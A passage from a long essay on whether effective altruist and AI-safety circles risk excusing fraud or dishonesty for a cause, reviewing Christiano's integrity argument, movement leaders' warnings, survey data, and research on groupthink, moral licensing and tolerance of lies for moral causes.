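Christiano's rule works well on the trader who wants to take customers' money and give it to AI safety. If customers knew he was the kind of person who would take their deposits for a good cause, they wouldn't deposit anything, and he would have nothing to take. Other consequentialist arguments against fraud usually rely on a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Under Christiano's rule there is no benefit to weigh, so the number of future lives the money might have saved doesn't matter.

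It does much less to prevent violence. Häggström's president doesn't need the Germans to trust him, and he could bomb them even if they all knew what kind of president he was. Greaves and MacAskill's condition about serious constraints has the opposite weakness, since it guards against killing but allows small lies. Accepting both would leave fewer gaps than accepting either one alone.

Christiano says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give the answer away, and he treats keeping his word as one benefit to weigh with others. He thinks a rule against ever breaking one's word is too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks it demands too little, because someone who keeps only to the letter of a promise is not a much better ally than someone with no scruples.

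He admits that a decision made today can't change what people believed about him yesterday. But people judge him by his past conduct, his reputation, the conduct of similar people and the way he comes across, and he thinks each of these gives him a reason to be trustworthy. Some of his reasons depend on updateless decision theory, under which people should follow the policy they would have wanted to adopt before knowing their situation. His case is weaker for readers who reject that theory.

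Christiano also argues that people who expect to get away with cheating still face about the same expected penalty. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her. Christiano expects her to hold it against Bob about ten times as much in the 5% case, which makes Bob's expected penalty the same either way (0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10). To deter cheating that she rarely notices, Alice has to punish it more heavily when she does notice. She has also seen less of how Bob behaves when he is hard to watch, so she learns more from each observation.

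The invented fraud from the previous section gains $1 billion if it stays secret and costs $3 billion if it is detected. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected result is a loss of $1 billion. Lowering the chance to 5% turns this into an expected gain of $800 million if the cost of detection stays at $3 billion. If Christiano is right and the cost rises to $30 billion, there is still an expected loss of $550 million.

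But the cost can't keep rising, because a cause can't lose more than it has. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, an essay published after FTX fell, Gwilym David Blunt gives an estimate of $46 billion for the funding committed to effective altruist organisations. If a scandal can cost no more than that, the fraud pays again once the chance of detection falls below about 2% (1 ÷ 47). Christiano expects some such exception, but thinks that it covers only extreme cases and that behaviour should change quickly outside them. He is probably right. But a person who badly wants to commit the fraud may easily convince himself that his chance of being caught is below 2%.

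Christiano usually doesn't try to work out when he can skimp on integrity. He finds it simpler to behave with integrity, and he is happy to give up a tiny bit of value for the benefit of the people around him.

One commenter on the forum did not accept the rule, replying that an ideal utilitarian would do whatever had the best expected results, and that people should treat honesty as a rule of thumb they might abandon in exceptional situations. Christiano answered that few effective altruists held this view, and that it was self-defeating because such a person shouldn't want anyone else to become an ideal utilitarian. The commenter was willing to accept that and kept the exception.

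Others wondered whether people would trust someone who was honest for Christiano's reasons. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an August 2022 forum post, points out that people place more trust in someone who abhors lying than in someone who only wants to avoid a reputation as a liar. If people can tell the difference, a consequentialist who wants the full benefits of trust has to care about honesty itself. This is a good argument for training oneself to do so, but it would do little to stop people who have just persuaded themselves to commit fraud.

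About six years after the essay, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed it but had become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences. He thought his attempts to force a consequentialist justification onto such norms had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error.

### What the movement's leaders wrote

Christiano was describing his own practice. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, which MacAskill posted on 8 March 2017, was closer to an official code. The Centre runs conferences and supports local groups, and MacAskill hoped the text would guide its volunteers and explain the movement to newcomers, including academics and journalists. One of the five principles is integrity, which the text describes as members' commitment to "strive to be honest and trustworthy" because trust, cooperation and accurate information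 are essential to doing good. Under the same principle, members also try to follow the rules of good conduct that let communities thrive, and they value the movement's reputation.

The principles also had support in AI safety. A later copy in *What is effective altruism?* lists eleven organisations and five individuals as supporters. They include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

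All the reasons in the integrity clause concern results. The clause doesn't cover cases where a lie would do more good than honesty, so a reader could conclude either that lying is allowed in those cases or that it isn't. A sophisticated consequentialist would say that such cases are too rare to mention in a short public document, but a less careful one might decide that his own situation is one of them.

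MacAskill had wanted something stronger. In an earlier post, he had suggested that the whole movement agree on a set of principles and that a panel of members make recommendations when somebody violated them. At the time, members could respond to misconduct only by acting together informally, which he thought was slow, unpleasant and possibly unfair. But people worried that the panel would give one body too much influence, that members would squabble over the principles and never agree, and that effective altruism would lose its flexibility if somebody could enforce an official view. MacAskill gave way and replaced the panel with four advisers who would comment on the Centre's own controversial decisions. He also invited other organisations to endorse the principles. Only community norms would enforce them, which he thought would protect against rigidity.

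As a result, the principles gave nobody the job of checking whether a large donor was honest. Blunt, who teaches international relations at the University of Sydney, thinks this kind of gap makes written limits nearly worthless. He compares MacAskill's rule against doing harm to a Hippocratic Oath without a medical association to enforce it. More harshly, he also compares it to the American slave codes, which forbade excessive cruelty but gave slaves no way to hold their owners to account. He thinks power over other people needs outside control even when the person who holds it is kind, because otherwise everyone else depends on that kindness continuing.

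The people who opposed the panel in 2017 also worried about uncontrolled power, but they thought the panel would have it. They had a point, since a committee that can declare who is a proper effective altruist could silence critics as easily as it could restrain donors. But an auditor with no say over doctrine could have investigated a donor's conduct without that risk.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, gave a firmer instruction in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about existential risk. In a list of things to avoid, he tells people worried about these risks never to act without integrity, even when the cause is immensely important and others are slow to act, because one person's misconduct could damage the whole cause's reputation. Ord wrote for the general public, but he could expect to reach officials too. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, he has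 advised bodies including the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British Prime Minister's Office.

Astronomical stakes don't weaken Ord's reason, because the more important the cause, the more there is to lose by disgracing it. The fraction *k* in the previous section measured this loss. Ord also describes the temptation accurately, telling people in the same passage as the instruction that he expects high stakes to make them feel they may do whatever it takes.

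In *What We Owe the Future*, a popular book published in August 2022, MacAskill argues that calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. He adds that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. Unlike most of the other reasons, this second one doesn't depend on anyone miscalculating or getting caught.

Daily Nous doubts that MacAskill believes the rule against doing harm, at least in that simple form, because a philosopher of his ability could immediately think of convincing counterexamples. The doubt is reasonable but proves little. MacAskill wrote "plausibly", and a person who is unsure whether harm is wrong in itself can still give the possibility some weight. He could also believe that the rule has exceptions but not think a popular book should list them. The wording leaves unclear how much the rule would restrain someone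 who found the exceptions more plausible than the rule.

The last warning came in September 2022, about two months before the collapse, when Holden Karnofsky posted "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" on the forum. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, told effective altruists not to take the idea of doing the most good to its limit. He argued that nobody knows exactly what the good is, and that maximising the wrong thing means sacrificing everything else for it. He recommended moderation and respect for many values, and thought most effective altruists already had both.

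In these texts, some of the movement's best-known members considered whether the cause could excuse wrongdoing and concluded that it couldn't. The publication dates rule out hindsight. But Janis was interested in whether people raise ethical doubts about the decision they are making. A trustee can agree with Ord's whole passage and still raise no questions about a donor at the next meeting, because it doesn't occur to him that the passage applies to his friends.

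Warnings may even make that easier, because people who belong to a movement that publishes warnings about fanaticism can conclude that it has dealt with the problem. Karnofsky's own post is an example. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would keep most of it but make the section on avoiding the pitfalls much less reassuring. He was more worried than before about effective altruism attracting and encouraging people who maximise dangerously, but wasn't sure what to do about it. These texts can't establish whether reassured members behave worse.

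### Constantin's complaint and the replies

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin, who thought that members were failing to follow such advice, published "EA Has A Lying Problem". In a follow-up, *Response to Criticism*, Constantin (2017) explained that she had quoted effective altruists' comments on forums and Facebook, interpreted the attitude behind them, and claimed that they showed a pervasive failure to value honesty enough.

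Constantin's argument is weakest where she infers a pervasive problem from the comments. A critic who searches a large online community for people being casual about honesty will certainly find some, and readers can't tell whether the attitude is common without knowing how many comments she passed over. Holly Elmore, an effective altruist, complained in a comment in the forum discussion *EA has a lying problem* that all the evidence came from online posts and that Constantin had extrapolated heavily from it.

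Another defender said that effective altruists had challenged all of Constantin's examples at the time, and he thought the movement's organisations usually admitted their mistakes publicly and changed their practice. He had also found people honest in his own dealings, though he was responding to someone who had found the opposite. If he was right about the examples, they show that some members were careless with the truth and that others objected. Those objections are evidence that the group did not take its own goodness for granted.

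Elmore's main complaint was that Constantin refused to question her own ethics. Elmore thought Constantin owed her readers an answer to the possibility that it really was better to persuade "easy marks" to take the pledge many effective altruists make to give at least 10% of their income to charity. According to a comment in the same discussion, movements like effective altruism usually die because insiders pick them apart, and keeping this one alive might be worth some compromises.

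Elmore was publicly using ends-justify-means reasoning, or at least asking people to consider it, nearly six years before FTX fell. But she put her case as a hypothetical, the means were pushy recruiting and incomplete candour, and the comments don't show that anybody acted on the argument. Still, Greaves and MacAskill's argument leaves open the danger of minor dishonesty for a large benefit, which is what members were discussing here.

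The remark about insiders is closer to groupthink than the remark about easy marks. If criticism from within can destroy a movement that saves lives, then every critic has a moral reason to keep quiet, and that reason gets stronger the more good the movement does. An effective altruist could therefore self-censor on principle, whereas the advisers Janis studied did so to preserve a pleasant atmosphere.

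One participant in the discussion seems to have noticed how convenient such reasoning is. They set out the case that careful deception is the easiest way to convince people who will never understand the details, and that one has to work with the world as it is. They then added in brackets that people tell themselves this story to feel better.

The movement treated Constantin better than Janis would have predicted. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with her main points but thought her essay lacked the cooperative spirit it was trying to promote. Constantin wrote that the replies had impressed her, because people answered her arguments and changed their minds on evidence instead of fighting. She had just accused these people of tolerating lies, so her praise is stronger evidence than a supporter's would be. But her essay was easy to accept graciously, because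 it blamed a general attitude and asked nobody to give up a donor. The response to a member who told a trustees' meeting which donor to give up would have been a better test.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys show what most members think better than a handful of essays and comments can, but the usual questions about moral theory miss the distinction that matters here. In the 2019 EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people in the movement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked respondents which moral view they favoured. A large majority chose consequentialism, mostly in its utilitarian form, which holds that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

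This doesn't prove that most effective altruists think the ends justify the means, though critics could take it that way. A person might choose "utilitarian" because she thinks a stranger's suffering matters as much as her neighbour's, or because she would kill one innocent person to save five. Many people who believe the first would refuse to do the second. The label also covers both Christiano and the commenter who disagreed with him about when dishonesty is acceptable.

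*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure these beliefs separately. Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare even when this requires real personal sacrifice. One of these is that people must give up their own leg if that is the only way to save somebody else's life in an emergency. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means to a greater good. Two of these are that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others, and that a government should use political oppression for a short time if nothing else would secure people's happiness.

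Two people with the same total can have very different views. Suppose one person gives every beneficence statement a 7 and every harm statement a 2, for a total of 35 + 8 = 43. Another gives the beneficence statements a total of 19 points and every harm statement a 6, which makes 19 + 24 = 43. The first would give up a great deal for strangers but won't hurt anyone to help them, while the second is lukewarm about helping strangers and fairly comfortable with sacrificing people. Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes are only weakly correlated in the general public. Higher scores on impartial beneficence tended to go with more empathic concern, and higher scores on instrumental harm with more psychopathic traits.

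Effective altruism calls for impartial beneficence, so high scores from its members on those five statements are expected and don't support the accusation, which concerns the four statements about harm. The usual definition of effective altruism neither permits nor forbids violating side constraints for the greater good, though the community separately promotes honesty as a value. A member can therefore score high or low on the harm statements and still be an effective altruist.

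Even a high harm score would be hard to interpret. The statements describe harm that is, by stipulation, necessary and effective. Yudkowsky denied only that a real person could know this, so he might score high on the scale while giving sound advice about conduct. The scale measures what people accept when they are told that the harm is necessary and will work, but someone considering fraud has to judge that for himself.

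The two surveys that AE Studio ran in 2024 also covered demographics and personality traits. Because the AI safety and effective altruism communities overlap, the company asked people in both samples how involved they were in alignment work. It found that its main results held when it changed the rules for sorting people into the two groups. This makes the surveys useful for comparing longtermist AI safety circles with the wider movement, since a single survey of effective altruists would make differences between them harder to see.

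AE Studio's respondents chose whether to take part, so nobody can calculate the real uncertainty in its results. It is larger than the margin of error for random samples of the same size, which for a result of 50% would be about 6 percentage points for the roughly 250 effective altruists and 9 for the 125 or so alignment researchers. The most relevant result is probably that effective altruists overestimated each other's enthusiasm for longtermist causes. Janis's illusion of unanimity is this kind of mistake, in which members think the group agrees on something when many of them privately don't. This mistake was about where to send money, though, and members might be more or less accurate about each other's views on honesty.

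Rethink Priorities also surveyed the community about FTX in December 2022, a few weeks after the collapse. More respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's organisations and leaders than about its principles, and a substantial minority had lost a good deal of trust in its leaders. These results are evidence against unquestioning loyalty. They also fit Schliesser's complaint, since members who blame leaders can avoid questioning the ideas. But members may have examined the principles closely and found nothing wrong with them.

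Surveys of members can also understate how much trust a scandal has destroyed, because people who lose enough of it leave and stop answering. Suppose 300 members of a hypothetical 1,000-member movement lose faith in its leaders, and half of those 300 quit. A survey of everyone who remained would find 150 distrustful members out of 850, or 18%, instead of the true 30%, and its figure would be even lower if more of the 300 had quit.

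Respondents also know which answer the movement approves of. By the end of 2022 any attentive member had read MacAskill's condemnation of ends-justify-means reasoning, and anyone who privately disagreed would have had good reasons, including consequentialist ones, not to say so on a questionnaire. Anonymity makes it easier to admit disagreement, but respondents still want to think well of themselves.

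Even if every respondent answered honestly, a survey would still describe the average member, who never had to decide whether to take a billionaire's money. The few trustees, grantmakers and advisers who did have to decide could have differed in either direction from the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample.

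## Psychological research on group morality and moral licensing

Trustees and grantmakers often decide in small groups, the same setting psychologists studied when they tested Janis's theory of groupthink. Some psychologists analyzed records of political disasters, while others watched students solve an assigned problem. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the about 25 years since Janis proposed the theory. Only some of those examined belief in inherent morality, the symptom in which members take their group's goodness for granted.

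### Analysts who disagree about the same case

In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) listed the symptoms each analyst had found in each historical case. The analysts contradict one another on belief in inherent morality.

In the Watergate affair, President Nixon and his advisers covered up the White House's involvement in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. In 1974, Bertram Raven found six of the eight symptoms of groupthink in the affair, including belief in the group's morality. Janis found seven in 1982, all except that belief, and still considered the cover-up his best example of groupthink. So a group can apparently be a prime example of groupthink without the symptom that critics of effective altruism care about most.

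Raven and Janis may have been describing different groups. Raven studied 12 people, who in his view disliked each other but badly wanted to stay close to Nixon. Janis counted only Nixon and four aides as the group that decided on the cover-up. Those five men knew they were hiding a crime, so they may have taken their own goodness for granted less than the wider staff did, though this is a guess. Both accounts are also narratives, in which the analyst decides what counts as an instance of a symptom.

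The disagreement over the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, is harder to explain because the analysts used the same document. Moorhead, Ference and Neck read the presidential commission's report on the accident and found all eight symptoms of groupthink in NASA's decision to launch. Esser found five, and belief in the group's inherent morality was not among them. The analysts probably interpreted the silence about ethics differently, depending on whether they saw launching despite the engineers' warnings as an ethical matter or a technical dispute about risk.

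In 1989, Esser and Lindoerfer tried to make the Challenger analysis more exact by coding 88 statements from the report as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. About two-thirds were evidence for it, and the share rose during the day before the launch. But Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, pointed out that groups normally show more agreement as they approach a decision, whether or not anything is wrong. Esser and Lindoerfer also acknowledged that they had no good decision to compare this one with.

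Hensley and Griffin applied a stricter standard than Janis in their study of Kent State University, whose trustees decided to build a gymnasium annexe on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. They required at least two examples of each groupthink symptom and counted each example towards only one symptom, whereas Janis had used Schlesinger's silence to illustrate several. Hensley and Griffin found seven symptoms, including belief in the group's morality.

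Even so, they had picked a decision that caused an uproar, and Aldag and Fuller think that choosing cases this way undermines most of the case studies. Suppose that 80% of all committees take their own goodness for granted. A researcher who examines ten disasters will find this symptom in about eight of them and may conclude that it causes disasters, even though it would appear about as often in ten successes. Aldag and Fuller also cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly infer that the group used a poor process.

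Philip Tetlock avoided some of these problems in 1979 by scoring leaders' public statements. He compared three decisions that Janis blamed on groupthink (the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) with two that Janis admired (the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis). In the groupthink cases, leaders spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about the United States and its allies. They were not significantly harsher about the Communist states, although Janis's theory predicts stereotyped views of opponents.

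Tetlock suggested that public statements were too insensitive a measure to show how leaders really saw their opponents. He may be right, but the finding that leaders praised their own country came from the same statements, so it is suspect too. A president who has just sent troops abroad has good reason to praise his country, whatever he has told his advisers. Such praise also doesn't establish a belief in inherent morality, because his advisers may have argued about the ethics in private beforehand.

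In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues published a more ambitious study of ten cases. For each case they used historians' accounts to describe the group's behaviour in a standard set of statements, then compared the result with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. Their results agreed with Janis's classification of his own seven cases. But they did not find groupthink in President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, where a looser study by Smith had found all eight symptoms. Carter's advisers seem to have deliberated quite carefully, even though the rescue failed.

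Raven returned to the subject in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) with a different explanation of how such groups go wrong. He suggested that both Kennedy's and Nixon's advisers had a "runaway norm", under which members tried to outdo one another in taking extreme action against an enemy. On this account, members don't have to believe the group is good, only to feel uncomfortable being less ruthless than the others.

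Raven also noted that Nixon's group came close to succeeding. Janis looked for moral complacency in decisions that failed, but researchers who study only failures will miss groups that do something wrong and get what they wanted.

### Teams in laboratories and companies

Unlike historians, experimenters can compare groups that differ in one respect. But they have had trouble measuring a group's belief in its own inherent morality, because it is hard to make students feel that their team is morally good during a task like solving a puzzle about car parts.

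Moorhead and Montanari measured the illusion of morality, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, in 1986. Business students competed in teams in a management simulation and then answered a questionnaire about the symptoms. Teams whose leaders promoted a favoured solution had a stronger illusion of morality and discouraged dissent more, but they also considered more alternatives, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

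The leaders in this study emerged from the teams rather than being assigned, so a team that was already pleased with itself might have produced a pushy leader, instead of the other way round. The questionnaire also didn't separate the symptoms very well. Answers about morality correlated with answers about unanimity and rationalisation, so a high score may mean little more than that the members agreed with each other.

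Fodor and Smith (1982) measured something closer to Janis's idea: the moral concern groups showed while working on a business case. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues report in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that groups showed more moral concern when their leader had a low need for power. Esser's table lists moral concern among Fodor and Smith's measures, but reports differences only in the numbers of facts and proposals that groups discussed. If Turner and colleagues are right, a domineering leader may stop people from raising ethical matters at all, but this is one experiment, and its reviewers describe it differently.

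The evidence about leaders in general is more consistent. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders shared less information or considered fewer solutions. In a 1994 study by Richardson, such groups also reported more self-censorship. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) tested the effect of directive leaders using measures of every groupthink symptom, but Esser had already found the separate scales in Richardson's questionnaire unreliable. Aldag and Fuller add that the finding is partly true by definition, since a group whose leader presses his own view and discourages discussion of alternatives will naturally discuss fewer of them.

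Janis's main precondition for groupthink, cohesion, has much weaker support. Experimenters have tried to produce it by putting friends together, telling strangers that they would get on, or offering a reward to the best group. Several found no effect. Leana found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because it is easier to disagree with people one knows. Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. However, their data suggested that cohesion might harm decisions in larger groups if it rests on members liking each other rather than on commitment to the task.

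Turner and colleagues got closer to Janis's prediction by combining cohesion with a threat. They put 180 undergraduates into groups of three. In the cohesive groups, members wore a group name and listed what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. Some groups also learned that the experimenters were filming them and would show the bad performances in training classes. Each group then had to advise a company whose assembly line was falling behind because of an ageing worker called Joe. These are the average ratings of their solutions, on a scale from 1 to 7:

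| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

In an experiment by Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups under threat did clearly worse than less cohesive ones under threat, as Janis would expect. But less cohesive groups that were not threatened did just as badly, and the symptoms of groupthink were not strongest in the cohesive, threatened groups. Turner and colleagues did not measure members' belief in their group's inherent morality, because it was not relevant to the task, a problem about an assembly line.

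In a later experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some of the cohesive, threatened groups a distraction that could serve as an excuse for failing, and those groups made better decisions. The researchers concluded that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's image. Their theory might apply well to a movement known for doing good, which has more of an image to protect than a group of three undergraduates. But the researchers threatened the students' image as competent people, and groups may defend an image of being good differently.

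Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991) tested a possible remedy. Their participants played prison administrators who had to make three decisions after a riot. Some were accountable individually, some as a group, and the rest not at all. Accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. They also made better decisions, as judged by a rater who compared them with two experts' choices. The effects were strongest when members were individually accountable. In a similar experiment the next year, accountable men shared influence more evenly, but accountable women did not.

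Kroon and colleagues expected accountability to help groups avoiding a frightening problem, but not groups carried away by a great opportunity. Longtermists who work on AI risk can be in either situation, because they think about human extinction and some have also had to decide what to do with a great deal of new money. If Kroon and colleagues are right, accountability would help trustees least when they are offered a very large sum of money.

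Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, questioned 108 employees from 30 teams in five large companies about a recent crisis. They measured six symptoms of groupthink. Pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship were associated with poor decision-making, as Janis would have predicted. Contrary to what he would have predicted, belief in the group's morality and the illusions of unanimity and invulnerability were associated with better decision-making and better reported performance.

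This more favourable set had a correlation of 0.47 with how well teams said they had done, and accounted for about 22% of the variation. Choi and Kim think that feeling good and united may raise morale and help a team carry out its plans. They also mention that the employees described the crisis after it was over, and that people who have just succeeded tend to remember their team as capable and decent. This probably explains at least part of the correlation.

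Their questionnaire also had only one item on morality: "We believed that our solution was right in the face of ethical consideration." A team might agree with this whether it had never thought about ethics or had spent a week on the ethics and changed its plan. Janis's symptom is an unquestioned belief in the group's morality, which this item can't distinguish from a carefully considered one. The study is still a reason not to assume that a group's confidence in its own goodness must be doing damage.

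*A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (Park, 2000) tested Janis's whole theory at once. Aldag reports that the results significantly supported only 2 of the theory's 23 predictions and significantly contradicted 7. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too generous.

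Aldag and Fuller concluded in 1993 that no study had fully tested Janis's theory of groupthink or produced results that all agreed with it. They noted that laboratory studies had used only students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. They also thought that some of the supposed symptoms, such as belief in the rightness of a decision, were common in all sorts of groups and could be beneficial. Turner and Pratkanis were more sympathetic to Janis, but they complained that textbooks presented groupthink as a fact. They found it ironic that a theory about the dangers of conformity owed so much of its success to uncritical acceptance.

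These results count against using Janis's list as a diagnostic test. A critic who finds one or two symptoms in an AI safety organisation can't infer that the others are present, or predict that the organisation will make bad decisions. The results don't rule out that groups sometimes overlook the ethics of what they are doing.

### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

Even if groupthink is a poor theory, people might still behave worse because they think well of themselves. Moral licensing is the hypothesis that doing or affirming something good makes people freer to act badly afterwards.

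Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the classic experiments in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In one, participants first chose between applicants for a job that anyone might do. For some participants, the best applicant was a woman or an African American, so choosing sensibly also let them show they weren't prejudiced. All participants then considered a second job, stereotypically associated with white men. Those who had already chosen a woman or an African American were more willing to reject a member of the same group for this job.

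The participants seem to have been reassuring themselves as well as managing their reputations. If they had only been willing to risk slight damage to the good impression they had already made, the effect should have disappeared when the audience for the second opinion didn't know about the first choice. Monin and Miller tested this, and the effect still appeared.

Psychologists have suggested two ways moral licensing might work. A person may treat good deeds as credit and knowingly spend some of it on a bad one. Or good deeds may act as credentials that change how the person sees their next act. For example, a man who has just hired a woman can tell himself that turning down another woman has nothing to do with her sex. The credentials version is closer to Janis's symptom, since the person doesn't notice doing anything wrong.

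Maryam Kouchaki extended the idea to groups in *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011). Participants who learned that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to say that a job suited a white person better, even though they hadn't done anything good themselves. If her result is sound, a new employee of a charity could feel licensed by donations that other people made before he arrived.

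The evidence for moral licensing is open to question, because the early experiments were small and some of the effects looked too big. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked students to write a story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Students who had used the flattering words gave about $1 on average, while the others gave more than $5. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to replicate findings from that paper and failed.

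Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing in a 2015 meta-analysis and estimated a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The true moral licensing effect is probably smaller than the published average, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this bias with two methods, one of which reduced the effect to about 0.18 standard deviations and the other to roughly zero. If the effect is 0.18, a randomly chosen licensed person would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 55% of the time. An experimenter would need nearly 500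 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and most early studies had far fewer.

Later work has not supported every version of the claim. *Green Consumption Does Not Make People Cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Kohlová, 2019) describes three failed attempts to replicate a well-known finding that buying environmentally friendly products makes people more likely to cheat. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was stronger when other people were watching, which suggests that reputation matters more than Monin and Miller thought. If the effect is large enough to matter, licensing would be a slightly greater concern for a movement that does its good deeds in public.

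A long line of evidence also supports the opposite effect, in which one good act leads to another. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly safe-driving sign on their front lawns. Fewer than one in five agreed when this was the first request, compared with about three in four of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. One explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful people, and then act accordingly.

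In *Rules or Consequences?* (2013), Gert Cornelissen and colleagues found that people who were thinking about outcomes tended to balance their behaviour, so that a good act made another one less likely, while people who were thinking in terms of rules tended to stay consistent. The finding is uncomfortable for effective altruists, most of whom favour consequentialism in surveys. It also gives consequentialists a practical reason to follow rules about honesty instead of reconsidering them each time.

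But Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues (2012) found that good acts which cost people something tended to lead to more good behaviour, while free ones could license bad behaviour. An effective altruist who gives away a tenth of her income has made a costly commitment, so on this evidence she should become more consistent in behaving well. Her focus on outcomes, though, would be expected to make her behave worse. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger, and both findings need large replications before anyone should rely on them.

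Moral licensing is a weak basis for accusing longtermists of anything serious. Most of the experiments concern small lapses, such as giving a bit less to charity or expressing a questionable opinion about a job applicant. Using the same term for fraud doesn't show that the same effect causes it.

### Lying for a cause one believes in

Research on moral conviction bears more directly on whether a good cause can excuse dubious means. A person has a moral conviction about an issue when she sees it as a matter of right and wrong, not just preference. In *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*, Mueller and Skitka (2017) studied what such people think of "transgressive advocacy", which means breaking a norm, for example by lying, to support a cause.

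Mueller and Skitka used a 2014 survey whose participants read a political monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides contraception and abortions. Participants thought the monologue was real, and learned whether its claims were true or false. They all valued honesty, but were more tolerant of a lie when it served an outcome they supported out of moral conviction. In UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, Mueller says that supporters seem to see such lies as an acceptable and perhaps necessary means to a higher moral end.

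This is ends-justify-means reasoning, or at least a willingness to go along with it, and it doesn't require anyone to be a consequentialist. People with strong convictions on either side of the abortion debate often think in absolute rules. So critics who trace the danger to utilitarian philosophy may be mistaken about its source. A longtermist could excuse a misleading statement about AI risk simply because she cares deeply about the issue, without ever having calculated the expected value of future lives.

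Skitka noted that people seemed fairly relaxed about lying for a moral end but weren't comfortable excusing heinous crimes. Greaves and MacAskill's argument from high stakes has a similar limit. If members of these circles excuse each other's conduct, they will probably excuse exaggeration and selective silence more often than violence. There are exceptions, such as some radical environmentalists who endangered loggers by hammering spikes into trees to stop logging.

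Mueller and Skitka's participants judged someone else's lie and did not have to tell one themselves. This makes the study less useful for explaining what makes people dishonest, but well suited to studying groups. A dishonest founder needs colleagues who will let things pass, and the participants were in the colleagues' position. However, they had nothing to lose by objecting, whereas a colleague might lose a job or a grant.

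Science Trends goes further and suggests that such tolerance may explain how American presidential candidates got away with lies in 2016. It cites PolitiFact, which rated more than three-quarters of the Donald Trump statements it checked as mostly false or worse. But PolitiFact doesn't check a random sample of what politicians say. Voters can also support a candidate they know to be dishonest because they like the other one even less, and one survey about one monologue can't distinguish between these explanations.

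### From small groups to a movement

A student in an experiment works for an hour with people she may never see again, while an effective altruist may have worked for years with colleagues who may also review her grant applications. The effective altruist should feel much more pressure to agree, so a weak effect in the laboratory doesn't rule out a strong one in an organisation. But she also has more time to change her mind, ask an outsider or write a critical blog post. It is unclear whether the added pressure or the added time matters more.

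Government officials in a crisis resemble her more in how much they think is at stake, but less in almost every other way. Kennedy's advisers planned the Bay of Pigs invasion in secret, whereas effective altruists argue about ethics on a public forum that strangers can join. None of the groupthink cases above involved a group like that. Public argument might protect a movement by exposing its members to objections they would otherwise miss. But a board that meets privately may not benefit much from the forum's debates, especially if nobody there knows what the board is about to decide.

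Professional ethicists are partly comparable to effective altruists, since they also spend their time arguing about right and wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors in several studies and found that the two groups behaved about the same. The ethicists were more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat was wrong, but the groups differed much less in whether they had eaten it recently. Arguing about morality doesn't seem to have made the ethicists behave much better, or to have licensed them to behave worse. Unlike ethicists, effective altruists have organised around acting on their conclusions, and many do give away a lot of money.

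The more useful results are about procedures. A chair can withhold her opinion until the others have spoken, and a board can make one named trustee responsible for checking a donor. The evidence for each is modest, but both take little effort, and a board could adopt them without first deciding whether it suffers from groupthink.

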